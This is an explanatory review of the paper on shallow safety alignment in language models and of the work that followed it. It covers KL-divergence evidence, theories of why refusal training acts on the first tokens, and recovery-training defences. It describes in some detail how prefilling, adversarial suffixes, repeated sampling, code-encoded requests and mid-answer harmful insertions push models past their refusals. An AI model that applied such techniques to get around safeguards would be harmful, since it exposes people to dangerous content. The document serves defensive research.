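# "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep": the paper, its remedies and the responses

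## The paper, its claim and the terms it uses

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that this training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so a model that starts a harmful answer will often finish it. They called this shallow safety alignment and traced several known kinds of attack to it.

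Xiangyu Qi led the work and wrote the paper with Ashwinee Panda, Kaifeng Lyu, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson at Princeton University, and with Xiao Ma, Subhrajit Roy and Ahmad Beirami at Google DeepMind. Mittal and Henderson were the co-principal investigators, according to a Princeton news article, *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025). Qi had moved to OpenAI by the time the article appeared in May 2025. OpenAI had also funded part of the research through a grant.

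The first version went online in June 2024, together with the code. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) presented the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. On 22 April 2025, ICLR (2025) named it one of three Outstanding Papers. The nine-member awards committee started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally high, then ranked the finalists on criteria such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour.

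### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Given a request, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible first token of the answer. A sampling procedure picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the second token, and so on to the end. Nothing in this procedure goes back to revise an earlier token. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is therefore a product:

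π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the model and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens in order. Every factor after the first depends on the earlier tokens, whether the model or someone else wrote them. Prefilling, which means fixing the opening tokens of an answer and letting the model continue, therefore affects everything that follows. A refusal prefix, the stock opening of a refusal such as "I cannot", also affects the rest of the answer, making a refusal the natural continuation.

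A base model has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then went on to gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training, replied in two sentences and stopped.

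Several methods turn a base model into an aligned model, which is trained to help users and refuse harmful requests. One of them, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good answers. Each token in an answer adjusts the model's probabilities at that token's position.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on whole answers. People compare answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their preferences to score answers. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the one people preferred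 more likely relative to the one they rejected.

### Measuring how far two models differ at each token

To find out where in an answer the aligned model departs from its base model, Qi and colleagues compare the two position by position. Both models read the same request and the same opening of an answer, up to but not including token t. Write p(v) for the probability that the aligned model gives to token v at that point, and q(v) for the probability that the base model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is then

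KL at position t = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the aligned model puts weight on tokens that have a low probability under the base model.

An invented example with only two options keeps the sum short. Suppose that the first token can open either a refusal or a compliant answer, and that the aligned model refuses with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.20. The divergence is

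0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.80) ≈ 1.557 − 0.074 ≈ 1.48 nats.

At token 20, nineteen tokens of a harmful answer are already in place. If both models give the same probabilities there, each logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the divergence is zero, so the safety training makes no difference to what comes next. The real models show a milder form of this pattern, in which the divergence is much higher over the first few tokens than later.

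The measure is not symmetrical. Qi and colleagues put the aligned model first, and swapping the models gives about 2.63 nats for the same figures. They also point out that the measure does not indicate whether a change is good or bad, since a model that had become more dangerous than its base model would show a divergence too. The curve can show where the model changed, but tests of behaviour are needed to establish that the change made it safer.

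The paper defines safety alignment as shallow if training changes the base model's probabilities primarily over the very first few output tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal. With deep safety alignment, a model can return to refusing even after its answer has begun harmfully. Neither definition sets a number of tokens or a threshold in nats, so depth is a matter of degree that a reader has to judge from the curves and from how well the model resists attacks.

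### The models, the requests and the judge

The experiments mainly use two open base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and the chat versions that their developers trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model has about seven billion parameters. Comparing base and chat versions requires access to both, which rules out proprietary systems whose base models outsiders cannot run. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered the safety training of these families the closest to that of leading proprietary models. Both families are old and small by late 2026, so the figures cannot be assumed to apply to current systems.

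The Llama chat model had nonetheless received thorough safety training for its time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models, describes how annotators wrote requests meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe replies for supervised fine-tuning. After collecting a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched entirely to RLHF, with a reward model devoted to safety. It then added context distillation, in which it generated answers using an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction.

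The test requests come from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that grew out of an earlier study by three of the same authors and others, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). For that study, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, including malware and fraud. They also built the judge, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4. The model receives the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and scores the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the request).

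The 2025 paper uses GPT-4 Turbo in this role and counts only the answers that score 5. The share of answers with that score is the harmfulness rate when the model is not under attack, and the attack success rate when it is. An answer that contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly give the user what they asked for scores 4 and is not counted. The published rates therefore leave out some answers that many readers would call harmful.

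To check how far GPT-4's ratings could be trusted, four of the 2023 study's authors rated 400 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, and compared their scores with GPT-4's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.539 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.792 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with the dividing line at 3. That is good agreement on whether an answer is harmful, but the later paper uses a dividing line of 5 and answers from other models.

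Searching for stock refusal phrases, the usual simple alternative, would have been worse. The 2023 study found harmful answers that such a search counted as refusals because they contained the word "illegal". The method would also have been nearly circular in a study of refusal openings, because it scores answers as safe for containing the phrases being studied.

By default, Qi and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. The top-p setting restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 60% of the probability. Under this setting, the aligned model in the two-option example above would always refuse, despite its 2% chance of complying. For tests that need the beginning of a harmful answer, they put all 330 requests to a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.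 They called the resulting pairs of requests and answers Harmful HEx-PHI.

### Where the idea came from

A year before the paper appeared, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had suggested in *LIMA* that alignment changes a model less than it seems to. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 chosen examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

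The evidence on safety was thin. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. A handful of examples can evidently teach a model to refuse some requests, but the experiment was not designed to test which part of the answer this training affects.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared a Llama 2 chat model with its base model position by position. The chat model answered 1,000 general instructions, and the paper measured how highly the base model ranked each token in the answers. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot".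 The KL divergence between the models fell as the answers went on.

That result is similar to the one Qi and colleagues report, but less worrying. Lin and colleagues compared the models on the aligned model's own answers, where agreement late in the answer is unsurprising because a base model tends to continue a polite and orderly opening in the same style. Qi and colleagues compared them on harmful answers, which the aligned model would hardly ever have started by itself. Agreement there means that, after the opening, the aligned model predicts the next token of a harmful answer much as the base model does.

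The broader hypothesis has since drawn objections. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), *LIMA* and similar studies showed that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment but did not establish how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds that the hypothesis leaves its key terms undefined and that its supporters rely on different evidence: some cite how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters have to change, and others what prompts alone can achieve.

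Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong. Base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning start writing long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

Qi and colleagues offer their findings as support for the hypothesis, but their claim is narrower and does not depend on it. Even if later training taught a model new ways to reason, its refusals could still be concentrated in the first few tokens.

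Attackers had also exploited the weakness before it had a name. In the introduction to the ICLR version, Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and credit Wei and colleagues (2023), Zou and colleagues (2023) and Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) with well-known jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safety training) that use different forms of the effect. They claim the common explanation of why these jailbreaks work as their own contribution. Their June 2024 introduction cited attacks of this kind but did not acknowledge that they had already exploited the effect.

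In the same passage, Qi and colleagues limit their claim by offering shallow alignment as a simple explanation for various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities". They make a stronger claim in the abstract of that version, where they write that the issue "universally" contributes to several attacks. In the 2024 abstract, they had said only that their findings help explain those attacks. The introduction is the better guide, and the rest of the paper is consistent with it. Qi and colleagues describe their two remedies, training a model to recover from a harmful start and protecting its first tokens during fine-tuning, as initial steps that future attacks may get around. They say that defending against every jailbreak is outside the paper's scope, and they acknowledge that safety can be deep in other senses, such as whether it survives later training. Mittal told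 O'Regan that deep safety alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

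## Why safety training changes mainly the first tokens

The aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested nearly always begin their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the chat version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To test how much a refusal depends on its opening, the researchers began the base models' answers with refusal prefixes like these, let the models write the rest, and counted the harmful answers.

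| Opening fixed in advance | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no fixed opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. The five-word opening therefore made the Llama base model look almost as safe as its chat version, and the Gemma base model slightly safer. The wording matters because an apology alone can lead into almost anything. After writing "but I cannot", people seldom go on to do the thing, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. These figures do not show that the base models wrote good refusals, though. The judge counts an answer as harmful only if it fully carries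 out the request, so an off-topic answer would also pass as harmless.

The experiment shows that training could make a base model appear safe just by raising the probability of a few opening words. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model then never produces the answer unaided, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest with certainty. The experiment doesn't show whether the training of Llama and Gemma took this shortcut, because a model with training that affected many more tokens might also open with "I cannot".

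### Evidence that training took the shortcut

Qi and colleagues ran the base and chat models from two model families over the harmful answers that their modified GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, and computed the KL divergence between base and chat model at each token. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

The early peak in divergence is the weaker part of this evidence. Lin and colleagues saw the same decline on general instructions, so some of the peak on harmful answers may reflect a change in style unrelated to safety. The low divergence at later tokens matters more for safety, because by then the text is harmful and a deeply aligned model should be turning away from it.

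Even there, KL divergence cannot distinguish changes in safety from changes in style. *EOPSA* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions, although it compares a student model with its teacher, not a chat model with its base. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of the diverging positions and 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest of the divergence came from function words and other differences that the paper classes as stylistic noise.

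### Four explanations and their assumptions

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what models encounter in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the model produced itself. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow a harmful opening.

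This is a plausible account of Llama 2, which Meta trained by both methods, but the paper could not test it by repeating that training because Meta has not released the data or the procedure. The account fits DPO less well. A DPO pair can include a complete harmful answer as the rejected one, and training then lowers the probability of tokens deep in that answer. If DPO also produces shallow alignment, something else must contribute to it.

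Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives where in an answer the training signal arises. The setting is training that lowers the expected harm of the model's own answers, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write hₜ for the harm to expect from the finished answer once the first t tokens are in place. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the model's weights, is then a sum over positions:

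∇E[harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ].

The second term in the covariance is the change in the weights that would make token yₜ more likely. A position contributes only if some tokens there lead to more harm than others. This is usually true at the first token, because "I cannot" and "Sure" begin very different answers. If the first k tokens determine how harmful the answer will be, later tokens don't change hₜ, so the covariance at their positions is zero. Young calls k the harm horizon and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, no matter how well the model is optimized.

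That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the exact result holds only if the opening completely determines how harmful the answer is. A language model gives every token some probability, so a harmful answer can always turn into a refusal at the next sentence. If the measure of harm gives such an answer a lower score than one that continues to the end, the opening has not fully determined the harm, and later positions can contribute. Deep alignment addresses this case, so the exact result does not apply to it.

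For harm that is only partly settled, Young proves that a position's contribution is at most proportional to the square root of its "harm information", the average variance in expected harm that the choice of token there creates. Because of the square root, this limit can be well above zero even when harm information is small. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model partway through a harmful answer turns back with probability 0.01, and that turning back reduces the harm from 1 to 0. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and its square root is about 0.10. For a first token that decides between harm 1 and harm 0 with even odds, the square root is √0.25 = 0.50. The limit at the later position is therefore about a fifth of the limit at the first.

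Later tokens contribute much less still because harmful openings are rare. The formula averages over the model's own openings, so if the model starts one answer in 1,000 harmfully, anything it could learn after such a start gets a weight of one in 1,000. This is the RLHF explanation from Qi and colleagues in mathematical form, and it holds whether or not the opening determines if the answer is harmful. On this reading, standard training gives a weak signal for deep alignment, which weakens further as the model gets better at refusing.

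Young also argues that the KL divergence at each position should follow the harm information. The derivation assumes weak pressure against harm and separate parameters for each position. Real models use the same weights at every position, so training on early positions can also shift late predictions. Young allows for this in an appendix, and adds that such shifts have no connection with harm beyond the harm horizon. The paper is purely theoretical, but an experiment could test whether, late in a harmful answer, the chat model differs from the base model without being any more likely to return to a refusal.

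In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain the effect through the base model's confidence. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already continue it, as the prefix experiment showed. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the refusal, but a probability already near 1 can't rise much. They assume that for any ε > 0, there is a point in the answer after which the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. They then prove that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in its weights. The argument covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, including the case that the first explanation leaves open.

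Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests from the data that Qi and colleagues released, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a soft analogue of their assumption, not a verification of it. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well.

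Even if a next-token probability of 0.5 counts as high, it is too low for the proof's bound to restrict anything. The proof measures how much the output probabilities change when the raw scores change, and bounds the square of that measure below 2ε. With ε = 0.5 the limit is 1, but algebra shows that the square can never exceed 0.25, whatever the probabilities are. The bound therefore restricts something only when ε is below 0.125, which means next-token probabilities above 0.875. The theorem about whole training runs also limits the total amount of training and assumes, without proof, that this amount is enough to fix the opening.

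A looser version of the argument still holds. In supervised fine-tuning, a token that currently has probability p pushes the raw scores with a strength between 1 − p and about 1.41 × (1 − p). An opening token at p = 0.05 gives a push of at least 0.95, and a later token at p = 0.5 gives one between 0.50 and 0.71. Each later token therefore changes the model less, but still substantially, and a refusal contains many more later tokens than opening ones. Qi and colleagues print an example refusal from Llama that is 325 tokens long.

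An average of 0.5 may also come from a mixture of near-certain and uncertain tokens. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and the smaller OLMo-7B, and found that they disagreed more often where the base model was less certain. Positions where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 made up 11% of the total but over 80% of the positions that alignment had changed. The comparison was not about safety, but it supports the idea that training acts where the base model is uncertain. Such positions are common at the start of an answer but also occur later, so the base model's confidence alone would not limit the change to the first few tokens.

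An earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), argues that the training signal is weaker for later tokens because of their position. On this account, early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive a signal from many parts of the training objective, while later tokens count only towards their own. The paper treats "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. Most of these were punctuation, formatting and common words. The sign is ambiguous, because the lower probability in the aligned model means that training has already pushed these tokens down.

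*ShallowDefend* (2026) helps to tell these accounts apart. It describes a model that assesses a request before stating a decision. The divergence between the aligned version and an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and faded afterwards. If a late position were enough to weaken the effect of training, the divergence near that token should have been small. The pattern fits better with Young's central idea that training acts where the model decides between a harmful and a harmless answer. In most chat models, that is in the first few tokens.

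### Newer models, and models that reason first

The original curves cover two models of about seven billion parameters. Bach and colleagues found the same shape in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. The later figure is low but not negligible, and it could reflect some safety alignment beyond the first tokens, a change of style or the side effect that Young describes.

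Other training can produce a different curve. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety and compared it with its base model. On safety data, the divergence stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stayed very low. The low divergence on general data makes it less likely that the training merely changed the model's style, but the curves alone do not show that the change was an improvement.

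Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The first token of the answer may come after hundreds of others, and a refusal could form anywhere among them. The three studies below looked for the point where it forms, but none compared an aligned model with its base model token by token, so they do not measure shallow alignment as Qi and colleagues define it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open models each generate five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers that shared only the request, so the chain affects whether the model refuses. They then took 32 requests for which the chain accounted for most of the variation in refusals and restarted the model after each successive sentence of the chain.

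In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied with a request. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, settled on whether to comply more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues had picked requests for which the chain of thought affected compliance, so this difference between the models may not hold for typical requests.

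Whether a reasoning model will refuse a request is usually predictable before its chain of thought begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of the chain, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one request that the model refused and one that it complied with, the classifier rated the refused request as the likelier refusal 84% to 95% of the time across four open reasoning models. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance, so the information came from the model's processing of the request.

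Ri and colleagues also cut reasoning chains short and sampled several answers from each partial chain. After the first 20% of a chain, its answers seldom differed in whether they refused. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests, and none of the four models showed a drop in both harmful compliance and needless refusals.

Predictability does not prove that the model has already made a decision. A plainly harmful request makes refusal easy to predict in any well-trained model, and Ri and colleagues accept that early predictability is not a fault in itself. The sampling result is stronger evidence of early commitment, but a fifth of a chain of thought can contain far more tokens than "I cannot". Ri and colleagues also leave open at what stage of training the early signal arises and whether much larger models behave the same way.

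In some weakly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal changes at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to compute a refusal score from a model's internal state and applied it at every token position. On harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. These results do not conflict with those of Ri and colleagues, who also tested models from the Phi and Qwen3 families, because the reasoning models from those families showed little or no fall.

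The score may not measure an intention to refuse. It could partly reflect whether the subject is harmful, because its training examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. Yin and colleagues found firmer evidence by disabling a small set of attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that lowered the score at the end of the chain. This raised the score and brought the attack success rate in poorly aligned models below 10%.

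## Attacks while the model is answering, and training it to recover

If safety training works mainly by making the model likely to start its answer with a refusal, an attacker only has to make the answer start some other way. Qi and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, none of which changes the model's weights.

Prefilling is the most direct of these attacks, because the attacker writes the start of the answer. The researchers took opening tokens from the answers in Harmful HEx-PHI and had the model continue from them. The attack success rate was 0% with no prefilled tokens, 42.1% with five and 57.0% with 40, then fell to about 48% with 80 and 160. Five tokens were enough to produce roughly three quarters of the peak rate, as one would expect if safety training had acted mostly on those positions.

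A suffix attack changes the request instead. A program searches for text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A short affirmative phrase is a much easier target than the whole harmful answer, and a shallowly aligned model goes on to produce the rest. These tests used GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

Repeated sampling needs no special text. The attacker collects many answers under varied sampling settings and keeps the most harmful one. If each answer independently has probability p of opening compliantly, the probability of at least one such opening in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 2% chance of compliance from the invented example in the first section, and sampling settings that allow that opening, the probability over 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. A model can therefore look safe when testers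 sample one answer per request and still fail often under this attack.

### Training on answers that turn back

In the extreme case from the previous section, where training blocks only the first harmful token, the model complies once that token is in place. Deep alignment requires the rest of the harmful answer to stay unlikely after its first k tokens, whether k is small or large.

To train for this, Qi and colleagues built 256 triplets, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They took most of the requests from an existing collection of red-teaming data (attempts to provoke harmful answers) and made sure none overlapped with the test sets. The original chat model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to remove its safeguards wrote the harmful answers.

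During training they drew a number k for each triplet and placed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, h₁ to hₖ, in front of the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which leaves an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, which produces a safety recovery example. These examples read oddly because the refusal can interrupt the harmful answer mid-sentence. Ordinary safety data hardly ever contains such turns, so the examples add something to it.

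The training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = 0.2 × E[ −log π(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ].

The first part makes the refusal more likely after the harmful opening. It doesn't make the opening more likely, because the model is given those tokens as input and isn't trained to predict them. The second part preserves usefulness by training the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. Its requests x′ come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and its answers y′ come from the original chat model. Each update used 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones, so ten passes over the triplets took only 160 updates.

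| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix attack, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

AdvBench comes from the paper that introduced the suffix attack, and MaliciousInstruct from the paper that introduced the sampling attack. The suffix figures are deliberately pessimistic. The search for a suffix sometimes fails to converge, so the researchers ran it ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful runs. The suffix attack on HEx-PHI shows the smallest improvement in the table, possibly because a suffix stays in the model's input throughout the answer and can keep influencing later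 tokens, whereas a prefilled opening only sets the start.

The model lost little usefulness. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, its score fell from 51.8 to 49.5. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose. Henderson was more cautious when he spoke to O'Regan, calling the trade-off between safety and usefulness "a careful balancing act". These benchmarks don't directly measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which one would expect extra refusal training to increase.

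### How far the protection reaches

Qi and colleagues repeated the training with shorter harmful openings, then prefilled up to 160 tokens. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
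| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Protection fades gradually beyond the trained depth. Training on openings of up to five tokens left the model almost as exposed at 160 tokens as it was before, but training on openings of up to 25 tokens halved the attack success rate at 160, more than six times the trained depth. The model seems to have learned something more general than a rule about particular positions, though not a habit of recovering that holds at every depth.

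The top row of the table is the untouched chat model, which is a weak baseline. A proper control would be the same model trained the same way on the same requests and refusals, but without harmful openings, and the paper doesn't include one. The researchers did vary the share of safety examples with a harmful opening, but the lowest share they tried was a quarter. These figures alone don't rule out that any extra practice in refusing would have helped.

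Lyu and colleagues later ran the missing comparison with the same safety data. A 25-token harmful opening succeeded in 75.3% of cases after training on plain refusals, but in only 3.8% after training on refusals that followed a harmful opening. They weighted safety more heavily and trained with openings of a fixed 50 tokens, so their percentages aren't comparable with those in the tables above, but the gap is far too wide for these details to explain. The harmful openings in the training data therefore account for the improvement against prefilling. The comparison does not cover suffix attacks or repeated sampling, where extra refusal training could still account for part of the improvement.

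The researchers also lacked Meta's data and procedure, so they could only patch a finished model, an approach they call "inherently sub-optimal". They tried it on one model, with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the patched model's safeguards, and an attack that writes harmful requests as code succeeded in 53.5% of cases, down from 82.5%. Training a model to recover from a bad start may not help much if it fails to recognise that a request written as code is harmful. The code attack's success fits Mittal's view that depth is necessary but not sufficient.

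### Harmful turns late in an answer

Recovery examples always put the harmful part first, but an answer can also turn harmful later. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that depth of alignment is an incomplete goal, because a language model tends to continue whatever it has most recently begun at any point in an answer, not only at the start. When they inserted a short harmful passage partway through refusals, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to produce harmful answers in more than 75% of cases.

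Recovery training helped less here than against prefilling. Attacks with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens succeeded 18.4% to 34.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% to 20.9% when passages of the same length came at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues' description of this as poor transfer seems too harsh, since the model trained on plain refusals failed in 76.6% to 85.8% of the same tests. Recovery training cut failures by well over half, even though it included no examples of this kind of attack.

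They then trained the model on refusals with harmful passages inserted, choosing from 32 random positions the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. Attack success on late turns fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%, while resistance to prefilling stayed about the same. This mostly extends the original remedy, because the training still teaches recovery, but from a wider range of bad positions.

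Someone who can insert text in the middle of an answer can usually write its opening too, so attacks that turn an answer harmful partway through matter mostly for models with well-protected openings. Answers can also turn harmful partway through without any inserted text. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined answers to 110 harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Of the ten answers where the model's initial preference for refusing was in the middle band, nine opened with a refusal and then turned harmful. Ten cases from a model with damaged safeguards are limited evidence, but they show that a model can begin by refusing and still give a harmful answer. The paper's defence therefore trains on the complete refusal, not just its opening.

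### Later approaches

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) makes the shallow refusal available again later in an answer, without changing the model's weights. Chat software puts a marker before each of the model's turns, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests straight after it. At intervals during an answer, the system copies the text so far, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues. A faster variant applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the marker, without generating the extra tokens.

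The classifier variant stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers, whether the harmful opening was dozens of tokens long or 2,500. Models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time after a harmful opening of 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a failure, so the other 60% were not necessarily harmful answers. Still, the decline is consistent with the one Qi and colleagues found with shorter harmful openings.

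The false alarm rate was no more than 1.8% on any of eight sets of harmless requests. The same tests give some idea of how often the models refuse needlessly, which the original evaluation left out. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8%, slightly fewer than the original model's 14.0%. But Zhang and colleagues report that recovery training increased needless refusals in Llama 2.

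They interpret their results as evidence that models have an innate sense of harmfulness that the marker unlocks. But they trained the classifier on hundreds of thousands of labelled internal states, so a more cautious reading is that its accuracy shows that information about harm is present in the model, not that the model would act on it unaided. The method protects a model only while the operator keeps the checks running, and a few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the answer.

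Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, put the protection in the weights by changing the order of training. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting from versions of three models with the safety training stripped out. This comes closer to aligning a model afresh than the patch on Llama 2 did. For each pair they computed

m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer),

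where cos is the similarity between numerical representations of two texts. A high m marks an easy pair, because the model's own answer is already closer to the safe one. Training runs from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, and here each stage takes the result of the previous stage as its new reference.

On Qwen3-8B, prefilling succeeded in 60.0% of cases after standard DPO and in 23.5% after the staged version. Across five attacks and three models, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, with needless refusals at or near zero. Resetting the reference may explain part of the gain, because it lets the model move further from its starting point, but the finer ordering seems to matter too. An earlier method that also resets the reference, but shuffles the pairs within each stage, lowered the success rate only to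 43.0% on Qwen3-8B.

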